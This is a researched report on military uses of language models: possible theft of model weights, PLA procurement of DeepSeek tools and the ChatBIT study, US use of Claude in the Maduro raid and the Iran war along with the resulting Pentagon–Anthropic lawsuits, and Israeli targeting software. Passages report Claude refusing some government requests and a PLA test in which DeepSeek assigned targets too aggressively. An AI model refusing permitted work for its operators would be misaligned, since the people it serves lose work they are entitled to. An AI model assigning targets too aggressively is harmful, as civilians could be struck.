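On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Reuters attributed the rating to two people familiar with the matter but could not verify it, according to its summary in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said neither is "even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

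Anthropic's own August risk report is better evidence about the company than either the unnamed sources or Rosen. In it, the company acknowledged that its security could not stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques. It also said that no other leading developer had reached the necessary level of security, though that is hard for it to know. Anthropic told the Financial Times that protecting the strongest models is a national security problem that needs government help. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* adds that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work.

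OpenAI told the newspaper that security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, according to Protothema. In 2025 it had tightened its rules by keeping internal systems offline unless someone approves a connection and by letting employees see only the projects they work on, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. RAND recommended measures of this kind, but outsiders can't tell from a list of them whether they would stop a state.

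None of this is evidence that anyone has stolen a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. ynet notes that the Financial Times report contained no sign of a successful theft by Chinese hackers. In the best-known cases of leaked model weights, the people who leaked them already had a copy. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted it online. In 2024 an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of its models. These cases became known because the files appeared in public.

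A state that stole weights would have good reason to keep them private. The public learned that APT31's exploit was a copy of an American one only about four years after a defender caught it in use. An agency could run a stolen model only on its own machines, where no outside defender would see it. The absence of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that none has happened, and a stolen model would not appear in any estimate of the lag.

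## The Chinese military and DeepSeek

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so any unit of China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), that has suitable chips can download a model and run it without stealing the weights or asking the company. It is much harder to find out whether the PLA has used one in an operation, because most of the public evidence is paperwork from the early stages of buying and research.

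### What each kind of document can prove

PLA units advertise for suppliers on a public procurement website, and military researchers file patents and publish in journals. The examples below are invented.

| Document | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tender | A unit asks for software that plans drone flights with DeepSeek | The unit wanted it | Whether anyone supplied it |
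| Award notice | The unit names the winning company and the price | The unit agreed to buy it | Whether the product arrived and worked |
| Patent application | A university describes a way to steer a swarm | Someone had the idea and wanted the rights | Whether anyone built it |
| Research paper | Engineers report a test in a simulated battle | The engineers say they ran an experiment | Whether it works outside the laboratory |
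| Brochure | A company lists the PLA as a customer | The company makes the claim | Whether the claim is true |
| Parade or exercise video | An armed robot dog walks past the camera | The machine exists and can walk | Who or what was controlling it |

A unit issues a tender for something it wants to obtain, so a tender does not establish even the first of the seven claims, that an actor has the inputs.

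Product launches are also staged. In February 2025 the state arms manufacturer Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that can supposedly carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 km/h. A Reuters investigation carried by The Jerusalem Post reports that DeepSeek powered it. At that speed the vehicle covers 14 metres every second, and a large language model can easily take a second to answer. DeepSeek's model may therefore only interpret orders or plan routes while other software steers.

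### ChatBIT and three questions for a chatbot

The best-known paper on a Chinese military language model came out before DeepSeek became famous. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of whom worked at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built a military tool called ChatBIT from Meta's Llama (Taipei Times, 2024).

In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) report a modest experiment. They built ChatBIT by further training a Llama model with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 dialogue records collected online. They then compared its answers to military questions with those of Vicuna-13B, another model derived from Llama. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on a measure called BLEU and 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on three versions of another, ROUGE.

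Both measures count the words or phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "the ship carries twelve missiles" and the model answers "the ship carries twenty missiles", four of the five words match, so the simplest version of ROUGE gives 80% even though the number is wrong. ChatBIT's small lead could come from more accurate answers or from closer imitation of the style of military writing.

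Many readers came away with a much more impressive figure for ChatBIT, around 90% of the performance of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model. It appeared in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open source Llama model*. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) attributes the figure to Vicuna. But Vicuna's developers had claimed 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, with GPT-4 as the judge.

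Reuters reported that the researchers did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, and that they described command decision-making as a use to explore in future. Cheung, however, writes that they consider ChatBIT ready for deployment. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* reports that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used the Reuters story to argue for a bill that could stop American companies from releasing open-weight models.

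Meta, defending its policy of publishing model weights, replied that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and that one outdated model was irrelevant. Its head of AI research, Joelle Pineau, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train a model. Her comparison is not quite fair, because adapting a finished model takes far less data than making one, as DeepSeek's own distilled models show.

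It is also unclear whether Meta had made the model public. Reuters identified it as Llama 2, which anyone could download, but Zhang and colleagues wrote "LLaMA-13B" in their abstract. That is the name of the first version, which the public could get only through the 2023 leak. Either way, the paper is good evidence that people in the PLA's research academy had a Llama model and had tested an adapted version, but not that any soldier or intelligence officer relied on it.

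Reporters can also misread a paper completely. In January 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that a PLA laboratory had connected its own military AI to Ernie, a chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu. Baidu's shares fell 11.5% on the next trading day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* reports that the paper contained a proposal for a system that did not exist yet and three prompts the researchers had typed into Ernie and a rival chatbot.

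The newspaper also reported that the chatbots had correctly predicted American moves in Libya in 2011, but the prompt that Pekingnology reproduces evidently describes the American raid of 1986. It lists F-111F bombers, which the US Air Force retired in 1996. Ernie's training data could have included accounts of the 1986 raid.

### Nine thousand requests

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has built a very large collection of PLA tenders. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They selected these from a larger set of procurement documents using keywords and a language model, which also translated them. They then read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the original Chinese.

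One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted a library of video, audio and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes. Many requests concerned finding ships and submarines. Most budgets were small, and suppliers often had only three to six months, which suggests the requests were for prototypes. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems.

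The PLA published these notices largely to attract companies that had not worked with it before. Secret programmes do not appear in the collection, and the PLA can place large orders with its established suppliers in other ways. The collection therefore probably overrepresents small experiments with commercial software relative to big projects.

CSET also defines "AI-related" broadly, including data collection and some hardware. Many of the network security requests never mention AI explicitly, and in the space requests the Chinese word for "target" may mean an object to observe. The total of 9,000 is therefore not a count of AI weapons projects.

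The documents are no longer online. The PLA may have removed them because foreigners were reading them, or the website may delete old notices. Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual documents, partly because the documents are sensitive, and invite readers to write to them with questions. Outsiders cannot easily check a quotation or look for requests that the researchers missed. If the PLA now publishes less, a drop in tenders would not show that it has become less interested.

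Award notices are stronger evidence because they record decisions to spend money. Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US* reports that CSET found 2,857 award notices for the same two years, naming 1,560 suppliers. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* reports that companies outside the traditional arms industry won 764 contracts, more than either of the other two groups it studied.

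One purchase can produce several notices, such as a declaration of intent followed by a tender, and the PLA may not publish every award. The ratio of 2,857 to 9,000, about a third, is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of requests that led to a purchase.

CSET researchers have since extended the work to DeepSeek. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions and analyse flight paths. In a March 2025 request, a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber range that could work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and offer "intelligent attack". "Intelligent attack" could mean software for attacking foreign networks or a simulated opponent for training defenders.

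McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA "is deploying" such models, but also that their documents do not support comprehensive claims about adoption. The second statement better fits the requests they describe. They argue for limiting Chinese access to American chips, and their article appeared as Congress was considering bills to do that.

### One request for sixteen chips

According to McFaul and Bresnick, a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips in May 2025. It wanted to use them with two language models, DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B, for electromagnetic and infrared modelling. The modelling probably involves calculating how objects look to radar and heat sensors, which helps with both finding aircraft and hiding them.

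The numbers in the request make technical sense. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two can hold the model, and sixteen leave plenty of room for adapting it. But sixteen are far too few to make a frontier model, since DeepSeek's V3 would have taken about 20 years to train on them. The laboratory evidently wanted to use existing models.

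The laboratory could certainly have downloaded the models. The 70-billion-weight model that DeepSeek released in January 2025 is a Llama model from Meta, trained further on answers from DeepSeek's R1. If the laboratory meant that one, it planned to run a partly American model on American chips.

The United States banned sales of the H100 to China in 2022, so a supplier would probably have needed smuggled chips to fill the request. The request does not show that any supplier offered them. An award notice would show that a supplier had promised them, and a later paper with results from H100s would be some evidence that they had arrived. Even a successful experiment would not mean that the software was in use at a radar station.

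We can therefore infer only that in May 2025 one PLA laboratory wanted to do research with two Chinese models and thought it worth asking for banned American chips. As for the seven claims, the laboratory could easily have had the models, but it had not shown that it had the chips, let alone a working system.

Reuters also found 35 patent applications that mention an older chip, the A100, filed over two years by academics at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and at a group of universities with a history of defence research. In a separate application from June 2025, the PLA's Rocket Force University of Engineering said it had trained a target-detection system on A100s. Reuters could not tell whether the chips had reached China before the ban.

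### DeepSeek in the tenders and papers

Those patents come from a Reuters review, carried by The Jerusalem Post in October 2025, of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek, and only one that named Alibaba's Qwen. Two dozen tenders and patents concerned drones that recognise targets or fly in formation with little human help. Reuters could not establish whether all of these products had been built.

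The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, reached a higher count. Its paper *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools built on DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau add that the PLA's website posts around 25,000 notices a day. At that rate, even 100 DeepSeek notices would be one in 45,000 of the roughly 4.5 million posted in six months. This shows how small a sample the analysts are working with, but not how important DeepSeek is to the PLA's work on AI, because armies also buy unrelated goods such as food and furniture.

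Cheung and Lau also found that most of the contracts went to private companies. One of the biggest winners, Shanxi 100 Trust, sells computers with Huawei chips. A contract with such a company is evidence that the PLA is paying for DeepSeek tools, but not that DeepSeek receives any of the money.

Some claims in the research papers are hard to believe. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and human planners would have needed 48 hours. That would give the planners about 17 seconds per scenario, so the comparison can hardly be with careful human planning. Reuters could not verify the result.

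Military papers also contain basic errors, at least as Cheung and Lau summarise them. One puts DeepSeek's model at about an eighth the size of GPT-4, although OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. Experts at an army artillery academy recommend V3 for small drones, saying it is more compact than R1. The full versions are the same size, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The experts may have meant smaller derived models, or they may have relied on second-hand descriptions.

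The same experts warned that V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Defence research institutes also complained of irregular delays and of tests too small to support statistical conclusions. These criticisms are more believable than the praise because they are specific and because praise would have been easier to give. They suggest that at least some PLA researchers have tested the models and found them unready for combat.

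### The State Department's accusation

In June 2025 an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official said that DeepSeek had provided services to PLA research institutions, beyond letting the PLA download its models, and that procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers mentioned the company more than 150 times. Reuters could not verify the procurement data.

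When Reuters asked about its own review that October, a State Department spokesperson publicly repeated the accusation in almost the same words, but the published reply added no evidence. DeepSeek and China's defence ministry did not answer Reuters' requests for comment.

The official claimed that the PLA wants and buys tools built on DeepSeek's models, and that the company itself helps the PLA. The tenders support the first claim, and 150 mentions across the whole arms industry would be consistent with the dozens that Cheung and Lau found. Mentions in tenders are poor evidence for the second claim, because a contractor can build a product on published weights without telling DeepSeek. A contract signed by DeepSeek, or proof that its engineers had adapted a model for a PLA institute, would be much better evidence.

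The American government may have such proof from intercepted messages. Chinese law requires companies to help with state intelligence work, so DeepSeek would find it hard to refuse a request. That makes the accusation plausible, but it also makes it harder to tell how willingly DeepSeek gave any help. The claim of direct help remains unproven to readers outside the government.

### Is there evidence of operational use?

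None of these studies documents the PLA using a DeepSeek model in a real operation. The closest is *Artificial Eyes*, a report from the American security company Recorded Future, in which Haver (2025) considers it "likely" that the PLA uses DeepSeek's models for intelligence work. Haver bases this judgment on a Chinese defence contractor's claim to have supplied the PLA with one. Haver also warns that vendors have a reason to exaggerate how well such tools work. The contractor had a similar reason to exaggerate its dealings with the PLA.

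A leading engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in aeronautical research. He was speaking about his own team, so this is fairly good evidence of use, though only in an office that designs fighter jets. Cheung and Lau report that Chinese police forces have also tried DeepSeek for surveillance and case files, but mostly use it to draft documents and do other basic tasks.

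The lack of evidence from operations is only weak evidence that the PLA has not used DeepSeek. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so the PLA has had few occasions to use it where an enemy, a journalist or wreckage could reveal it. An intelligence officer who used DeepSeek on an isolated computer to summarise foreign news would leave no trace visible to outsiders.

### Months of lag and years of fielding

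Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones range from about 3 to 12 months. Some analysts think this lag is a poor guide to military strength, because armies need years to turn a model into equipment soldiers can rely on. They have to connect it to sensors and radios, secure it, test it, train people and change how units work. In a September 2026 CSET report, Andrew Lohn argues more broadly that winning the AI race guarantees no military benefit without a plan for turning capability into victory.

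The argument is partly right, and a simple calculation shows where it fails. If *L* is the lag between the models, *C* the time China needs to field one and *A* the time America needs, the PLA gets an equivalent system

*L* + *C* − *A*

months after the American military. Suppose the lag is 8 months and the Americans need 36 months to field a model. If the PLA needs only 24, it gets its system 4 months before them. But if the PLA also needs 36, it is still 8 months behind. Slow fielding on both sides does not remove the lag. What matters is which side is slower, and by how much.

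The PLA's deadlines of three to six months apply to prototypes, and there is little public evidence of how many reach the troops. In the United States, CSET describes the approval process for military software as a major barrier to delivering it quickly. Probasco and colleagues conclude that America's lead in models does not mean its military will be better at deploying them.

The type of task also matters. A lag of months makes little difference for translating documents or sorting satellite pictures if last year's model is good enough, as it may be. Fielding a drone or a command system for the first time takes much longer than the lag between models. Later models can be added faster if the designers plan for it, as the Anhui unit apparently did by asking for compatibility with "other large models". Hacking needs the least preparation. An operator can start using a new model on the day it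 comes out, so a lead of a few months could matter a great deal.

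## The US military's use of Claude in Venezuela and Iran

The PLA has fought no major war since language models appeared, but US forces began two large operations in the first two months of 2026. On 3 January they captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas, and by 28 February they were bombing Iran. American newspapers reported that the military used Anthropic's Claude in both operations. Armed forces and their suppliers usually refuse to discuss such matters, but the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over the terms of use, and each had to describe on the record how the military used Claude.

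### How Claude reached classified networks

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts about the government's access to Claude. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. A fact is undisputed if the other side offered no evidence against it, and judges do not investigate such facts themselves. According to Anthropic's *Complaint* (2026), Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems.

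The arrangement falls somewhere between access and possession. Once Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" that copy. Anthropic told an appeals court the same thing in April, Newsday reports. The Pentagon could therefore have kept running Claude after its contract ended if the companies hosting the model cooperated. But it still needed Anthropic for newer versions, and it had to accept whatever refusals Anthropic had trained into the model.

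Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts either, or read the risk scores that Claude Gov records for them, so it has no logs of what the military did with Claude. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites a source who said Anthropic was confident that the military had always complied with its usage policy. That confidence must have come largely from what the Pentagon and its contractors told the company.

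### Palantir and the Maven Smart System

A model on a secure server is of little use to an officer planning a strike until it is connected to the officer's data and software. Palantir, an American data company, did much of the work of connecting Claude. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic began offering its technology to the Pentagon through Palantir in 2024.

Palantir's best-known military product, the Maven Smart System, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone footage automatically. The system puts satellite images, video and intelligence reports on one map, where staff can propose targets and send them up for approval.

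Planning a strike with such a system might begin when an image-recognition model marks a possible missile launcher on a satellite picture. An analyst then asks a language model to find and summarise every report that mentions the place. Staff compare the location with a list of protected sites, the software suggests which aircraft could reach it, and a commander approves or rejects the strike. Claude would most likely search for and summarise the reports, while other software spots the launcher. An official who credits "AI" with finding a target may therefore not be talking about Claude.

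This fits the most specific public account of Claude's work, which comes from a source that CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* describes as directly familiar with Claude's military capabilities. The source said Claude's main task was to sift through large numbers of intelligence reports, find patterns and summarise them, and that people still ran the targeting process. Press reports in March described Claude as running inside Maven. The statements in the California case are vaguer, referring to "our warfighting systems" and to an unnamed vendor of operational support software.

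### The first reports on the Maduro raid

On 13 February, the Wall Street Journal was the first to report that the military had used Claude in the operation to capture Maduro, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. The article, as republished by To Vima, attributed this to people familiar with the matter. The Journal did not describe what Claude did. The Defense Department declined to comment, and Anthropic said it could not comment on whether anyone had used Claude in any particular operation.

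Much of the other coverage repeats the Journal's report. Reuters' *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that Reuters could not immediately verify it, and NPR's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) has a similar warning. Some outlets made the claim stronger. Fox News' headline, *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid*, credits Claude with affecting the outcome, which the Journal had not claimed. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) summarised the same report as describing AI-enabled targeting that helped with the bombing of Caracas. The syndicated version of the Wall Street Journal's report mentions the bombing and the use of Claude without connecting them.

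Two people with knowledge of the situation told Axios that the military had used Claude during the active operation as well as in the preparations. Axios could not confirm what Claude had done, though it noted that the military had previously used Claude to analyse satellite imagery and intelligence. It also could not tell whether the use was connected to Palantir, which the Journal's sources had stated as fact. That difference suggests that Axios did not simply repeat the Journal, but some of the same officials may have spoken to both. The public therefore had at most two independent reports in February.

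The Journal also pointed out that Anthropic's usage guidelines prohibit using Claude to facilitate violence, but the Pentagon's contractors had agreed to a looser policy. Judge Lin found that this policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, while prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Analysing intelligence for the raid would therefore not have breached its terms.

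### What each side put on the record

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic it had to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. He allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies like the Pentagon "who are using Anthropic's products, at various levels". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued in California and Washington on 9 March.

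Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, had written the four-page memo justifying the designation. In it he complained that "during a time of active military operations" Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology, although their terms clearly permitted it. He later explained in a court declaration that an unnamed Anthropic executive had commented to a software vendor on Claude's use during an operation. Lin also recorded as undisputed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use of its tools in that situation.

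Lin did not name the operation, but Michael had already discussed the raid publicly. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reports on a podcast in which Michael described what led to the feud. After the Maduro raid, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used its AI. Michael recalled wondering what would happen if the software failed or refused a request in "the next fight like this one". His words imply that the military used Claude in the raid, though he did not say so outright in the passages Ma quotes.

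Anthropic gave a different account of its contact with Palantir. In February it told Axios that it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with Palantir except in "routine discussions on strictly technical matters". This statement is compatible with Amodei's assurance to the Pentagon if he gave the assurance later that month. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law or something else. The executive may also simply have wanted to know about Claude's use, because Anthropic cannot see its customer's prompts.

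The two sides' accounts agree closely enough to show that Claude was in a system that supported a real operation, very probably the Maduro raid. The documents add much to the February reports because Michael signed a memo and a declaration that the other side could challenge. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the parties had opposite interests. Michael needed to show that Claude mattered in combat, since otherwise its failure would not endanger anyone, and Anthropic benefited from showing how much the government had trusted it.

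Michael's claims about the danger have held up less well than his account of how Claude was used. His memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but Judge Lin found nothing in the record to explain how, and the government later backed away from the claim. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. Other emails between the two, which became public at the end of June (The Next Web, 2026), show them arguing over the same two restrictions.

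In an order of 8 April in the Washington case, three appeals judges wrote more broadly that the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). They gave this as background and presumably took it from the parties, so it is not independent evidence.

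PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the appeal record also describes Claude refusing government requests, some of which involved classified documents, threat assessments or intercepted material describing violence. The article is partisan commentary and contradicts itself about which judge wrote the majority opinion, so its account of the refusals needs confirmation. If the account is right, the refusals are evidence that officials tried to use Claude for such work.

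### Claude in the war on Iran

More news organisations have reported Claude's use in Iran than in Venezuela, but officials have said less on the record about its use in Iran. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Claude in Iran for intelligence assessments and identifying targets. NPR and Tom's Hardware both repeat this report, though NPR says it had not confirmed it. The Washington Post, as quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, reported in late March that the Pentagon was still using Claude "in support of its bombing campaign in Iran". Euronews also mentions reports, attributed only to American media, that the military had used Claude in preparing the operation against Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

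CBS News cites its own sources, but its article is inconsistent. It first reports that, according to people familiar with the military's AI tools, forces are "likely" using Claude in the operation against Iran. It later states as fact that the Pentagon is still using Anthropic's products there. The sourcing better supports "likely". CBS News could not verify whether the military had used Claude in the 28 February strike that hit a girls' school.

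US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has confirmed using AI in the war, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The headline adds that humans make the final decisions. It doesn't name a model, and "advanced AI tools" could refer only to image recognition. But Claude was the only large language model running on the Pentagon's classified systems when the war began, and officers plan strikes on such systems. If they used a language model in the first days of the bombing, it was almost certainly Claude.

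In an internal memo on 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its leaders to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. CBS News reports that a Pentagon memo, probably this one, hinted at the use of Anthropic's AI in nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defence and cyber warfare. The memo is good evidence that Claude was widely installed, since an office that orders a product's removal presumably thinks that someone has installed it. It is much weaker evidence that Claude had anything to do with nuclear weapons, because the order may have named sensitive areas as a precaution.

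US forces likely used Claude to process intelligence for the war in Iran, but nobody has connected Claude to a particular strike with evidence that others can examine.

### A thousand targets a day

The best-known figure about AI in the war comes from Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. He told CBS News that the military was "processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and striking the majority of them". He added that the next strike could follow in under four hours.

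Montgomery knows how the Navy plans strikes, and he may well talk to serving officers. But he had retired, and CBS News does not explain how he knew the figure. It includes him among several experts who described "likely scenarios", because the Pentagon had not said exactly how it was using AI. He could have seen internal numbers, heard them second-hand or estimated them from public briefings. The article quotes no official who confirms the figure, and the statement that humans make the final calls gives no number of targets. The claim might rate a B6 on NATO's scale, because readers have no basis for judging the number.

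Montgomery's figure is for *potential* targets, and he credited "AI" with the analysis without naming Claude. An image-recognition model might have found most of them, with Claude summarising the reports on a few. His statement doesn't support the claim that Claude picks a thousand targets a day.

If the figure of a thousand targets a day is right, the people approving strikes would have had to review one every 86 seconds on average. If 20 teams shared the work around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target, which may be enough to check a known missile base but not an unfamiliar building in a city. With 200 teams, each would have had almost five hours. Montgomery said that a human was still in the loop, but how much that person could check depends on the number of teams, which nobody has published.

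### GenAI.mil and its 1.5 million users

The Pentagon is much more open about AI use in its offices than in military operations. GenAI.mil, its portal for chatbots on unclassified networks, reportedly had over 1.3 million users by May 2026 and 1.5 million by June. The Wall Street Journal had said in February that some three million people used it. That is about the size of the whole department, so it was probably the number of people who could log in. By June, about half of them had apparently done so. These figures don't show how many people kept using it.

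Euronews reports that the portal offers Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. It also has a version of ChatGPT, which To Vima says is for analysing documents, writing reports and supporting research. Such work can contribute to a war, for example by helping staff order fuel, but drafting a leave policy counts as use of the portal just as much as planning a convoy does.

Adoption figures are not even a rough measure of combat use. If 20 officers used a language model to help choose every target in a war, they would add only 20 to the total. That total is the biggest public number about military AI, but it leaves out Claude, the model with the best evidence of use in an operation, because the breakdown in early 2026 began with talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil.

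### Did Claude help?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told Euronews she was surprised by how suddenly the military deployed these tools. Because language models make so many errors, she doubted they could succeed "in any military settings at all". Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thinks the military is still in a trial phase, testing the systems in live operations. She also said outsiders can see little of this use because software doesn't leave the kind of trace that a particular type of ammunition does.

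The success of the raid to capture Maduro is very weak evidence that Claude was useful, because an operation can succeed for many reasons. Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations thought that Claude had probably done mundane work such as analysing satellite images, in which case the troops might have captured Maduro just as quickly without it. Verdi nevertheless expected the United States to keep using such models because the operations in Venezuela and Iran had both been "seemingly very effective".

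Speed alone doesn't show that a targeting system is useful either. Suppose, using invented figures, that software proposes 1,000 targets a day and 3% of them are wrong. If reviewers catch two-thirds of those errors, they approve ten mistaken strikes a day. A slower process that proposed 200 targets a day, with the same error rate and the same share of errors caught, would lead to two. Whether the faster process is better depends on what the additional correct strikes achieve and whom the mistaken ones kill.

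Some evidence, however, suggests that the Pentagon found Claude useful. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", according to a description of the meeting that the government did not dispute. Michael said that the Pentagon's leaders were alarmed to find themselves so dependent on one supplier. His statement is more believable because he wanted to ban that supplier, which made the admission awkward. The Pentagon also gave itself six months to remove a product that it called a danger to national security, so its officers presumably thought Claude had some use.

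However, an organisation can depend on software that does not work especially well. Michael told the podcast that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded", and that its rivals had been less aggressive about sending engineers to work with customers. Any product embedded in this way is slow and expensive to replace. Montgomery, who is enthusiastic about AI, told CBS News that the military could fight a war without AI, though this would be "less desirable".

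Khlaaf's conclusion probably goes too far for tasks that people can check. A model that finds the right ten reports among 5,000 may save an analyst hours, even if its summary contains a mistake that she corrects when she reads them. Khlaaf's criticism is stronger when nobody has time to read the originals. The Pentagon could test this by giving two groups of analysts the same reports from a past operation, letting only one group use Claude, and comparing what each group missed. It has not published any such comparison.

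### New suppliers and an unfinished case

Michael responded to the dispute by looking for more suppliers. Ma reports that he told the podcast he wanted all of them on the same terms because "I need redundancy". OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks within hours of the break with Anthropic. By 9 March, Pentagon officials said they had cleared OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI for classified systems, according to NPR. Google was rolling out AI agents for unclassified work, and the Pentagon wanted Google's models on classified networks too.

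These agreements show at most that the military could use the companies' models. Axios could not tell whether it had used any models other than Anthropic's in Venezuela, and no lawsuit has forced OpenAI or xAI to discuss whether theirs were used. OpenAI has said that its agreement respects limits on autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and high-stakes automated decisions. Two of these limits resemble the restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", but OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken Anthropic's customer.

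The courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which requires an adversary. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a broader law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges were concerned with restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude before delivery, so they did not treat its inability to reach a deployed copy as decisive.

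Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, while other agencies can still buy it. The 180-day period in the March memo ended on 1 September, but ETV Bharat described the removal as still under way later that month. The Pentagon may have copies of Claude running on some classified networks, and Anthropic has no way to check.

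## AI targeting in Gaza

The dispute over Claude produced signed statements about how the US military had used it. The evidence about AI in Israel's war in Gaza comes mainly from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously and from internal Microsoft records that reporters saw. The officers described the Gospel and Lavender, targeting software that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) built itself. The Microsoft records concern commercial software that the IDF rented, including OpenAI's models. News reports often call all of these programs "AI", although they do very different work.

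### The Gospel

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other objects for the IDF to attack. The IDF (2024) describes it as a tool that combines data from many sources and points an analyst to objects more likely to have a military connection. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the London defence institute RUSI, lists the material the IDF's targeting directorate uses, including drone footage, intercepted communications and records of people's movements. The directorate's job is to build a bank of targets before a war starts.

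The IDF had publicised much of this itself. It first used the Gospel in an operation in Gaza in 2021. According to IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute, another program, Fire Factory, which speeds up the planning of air strikes, was first used in combat the same year. On 2 November 2023, less than four weeks after the Hamas-led attack on Israel that began the current war, the IDF posted that the directorate was using the Gospel to produce targets quickly. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December, and that the IDF claimed to be using AI to select many of them.

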